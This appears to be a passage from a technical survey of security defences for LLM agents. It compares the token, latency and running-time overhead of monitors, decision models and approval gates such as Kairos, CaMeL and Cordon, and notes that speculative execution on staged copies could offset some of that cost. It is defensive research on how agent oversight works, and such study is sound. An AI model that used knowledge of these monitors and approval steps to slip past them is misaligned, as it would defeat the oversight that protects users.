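Kairos used 17.7% more tokens than an undefended agent on ordinary tasks and 33.6% more under attack. The decision model accounted for all the extra tokens. CaMeL reportedly uses nearly three times as many tokens as a single-model agent. Kairos's monitor adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each permitted request, which is negligible next to the time the agent's model takes for each step. These times exclude calls to the decision model, which the agent must wait for whenever the policy defers a fetch.

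A smaller decision model might be enough. In a test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, a mid-sized model did about as well as the largest one. The smallest lowered the overall score by 11 to 13 points with two of the three agents, but the banking set has only 16 ordinary tasks, so that drop amounts to about two tasks.

Cordon's effect on running time depended on whether the approver accepted the risky actions. When the approver accepted them all, the average time per workflow rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. When the approver rejected them, it fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped sooner. Token use fell by about a quarter in both cases, but it probably wouldn't fall as much in ordinary work, which has fewer risky actions to cut short.

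Speculation can also make an agent faster. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that predicts an agent's next tool calls and runs them early on a copy of its files. It keeps a result only if the result is still valid when the agent reaches that step. This made coding agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast. The system doesn't check whether the user authorised an action, but it relies on the same kind of staged copy as Kairos. A developer who builds staging for security might therefore offset some of the overhead by also using it for speed.
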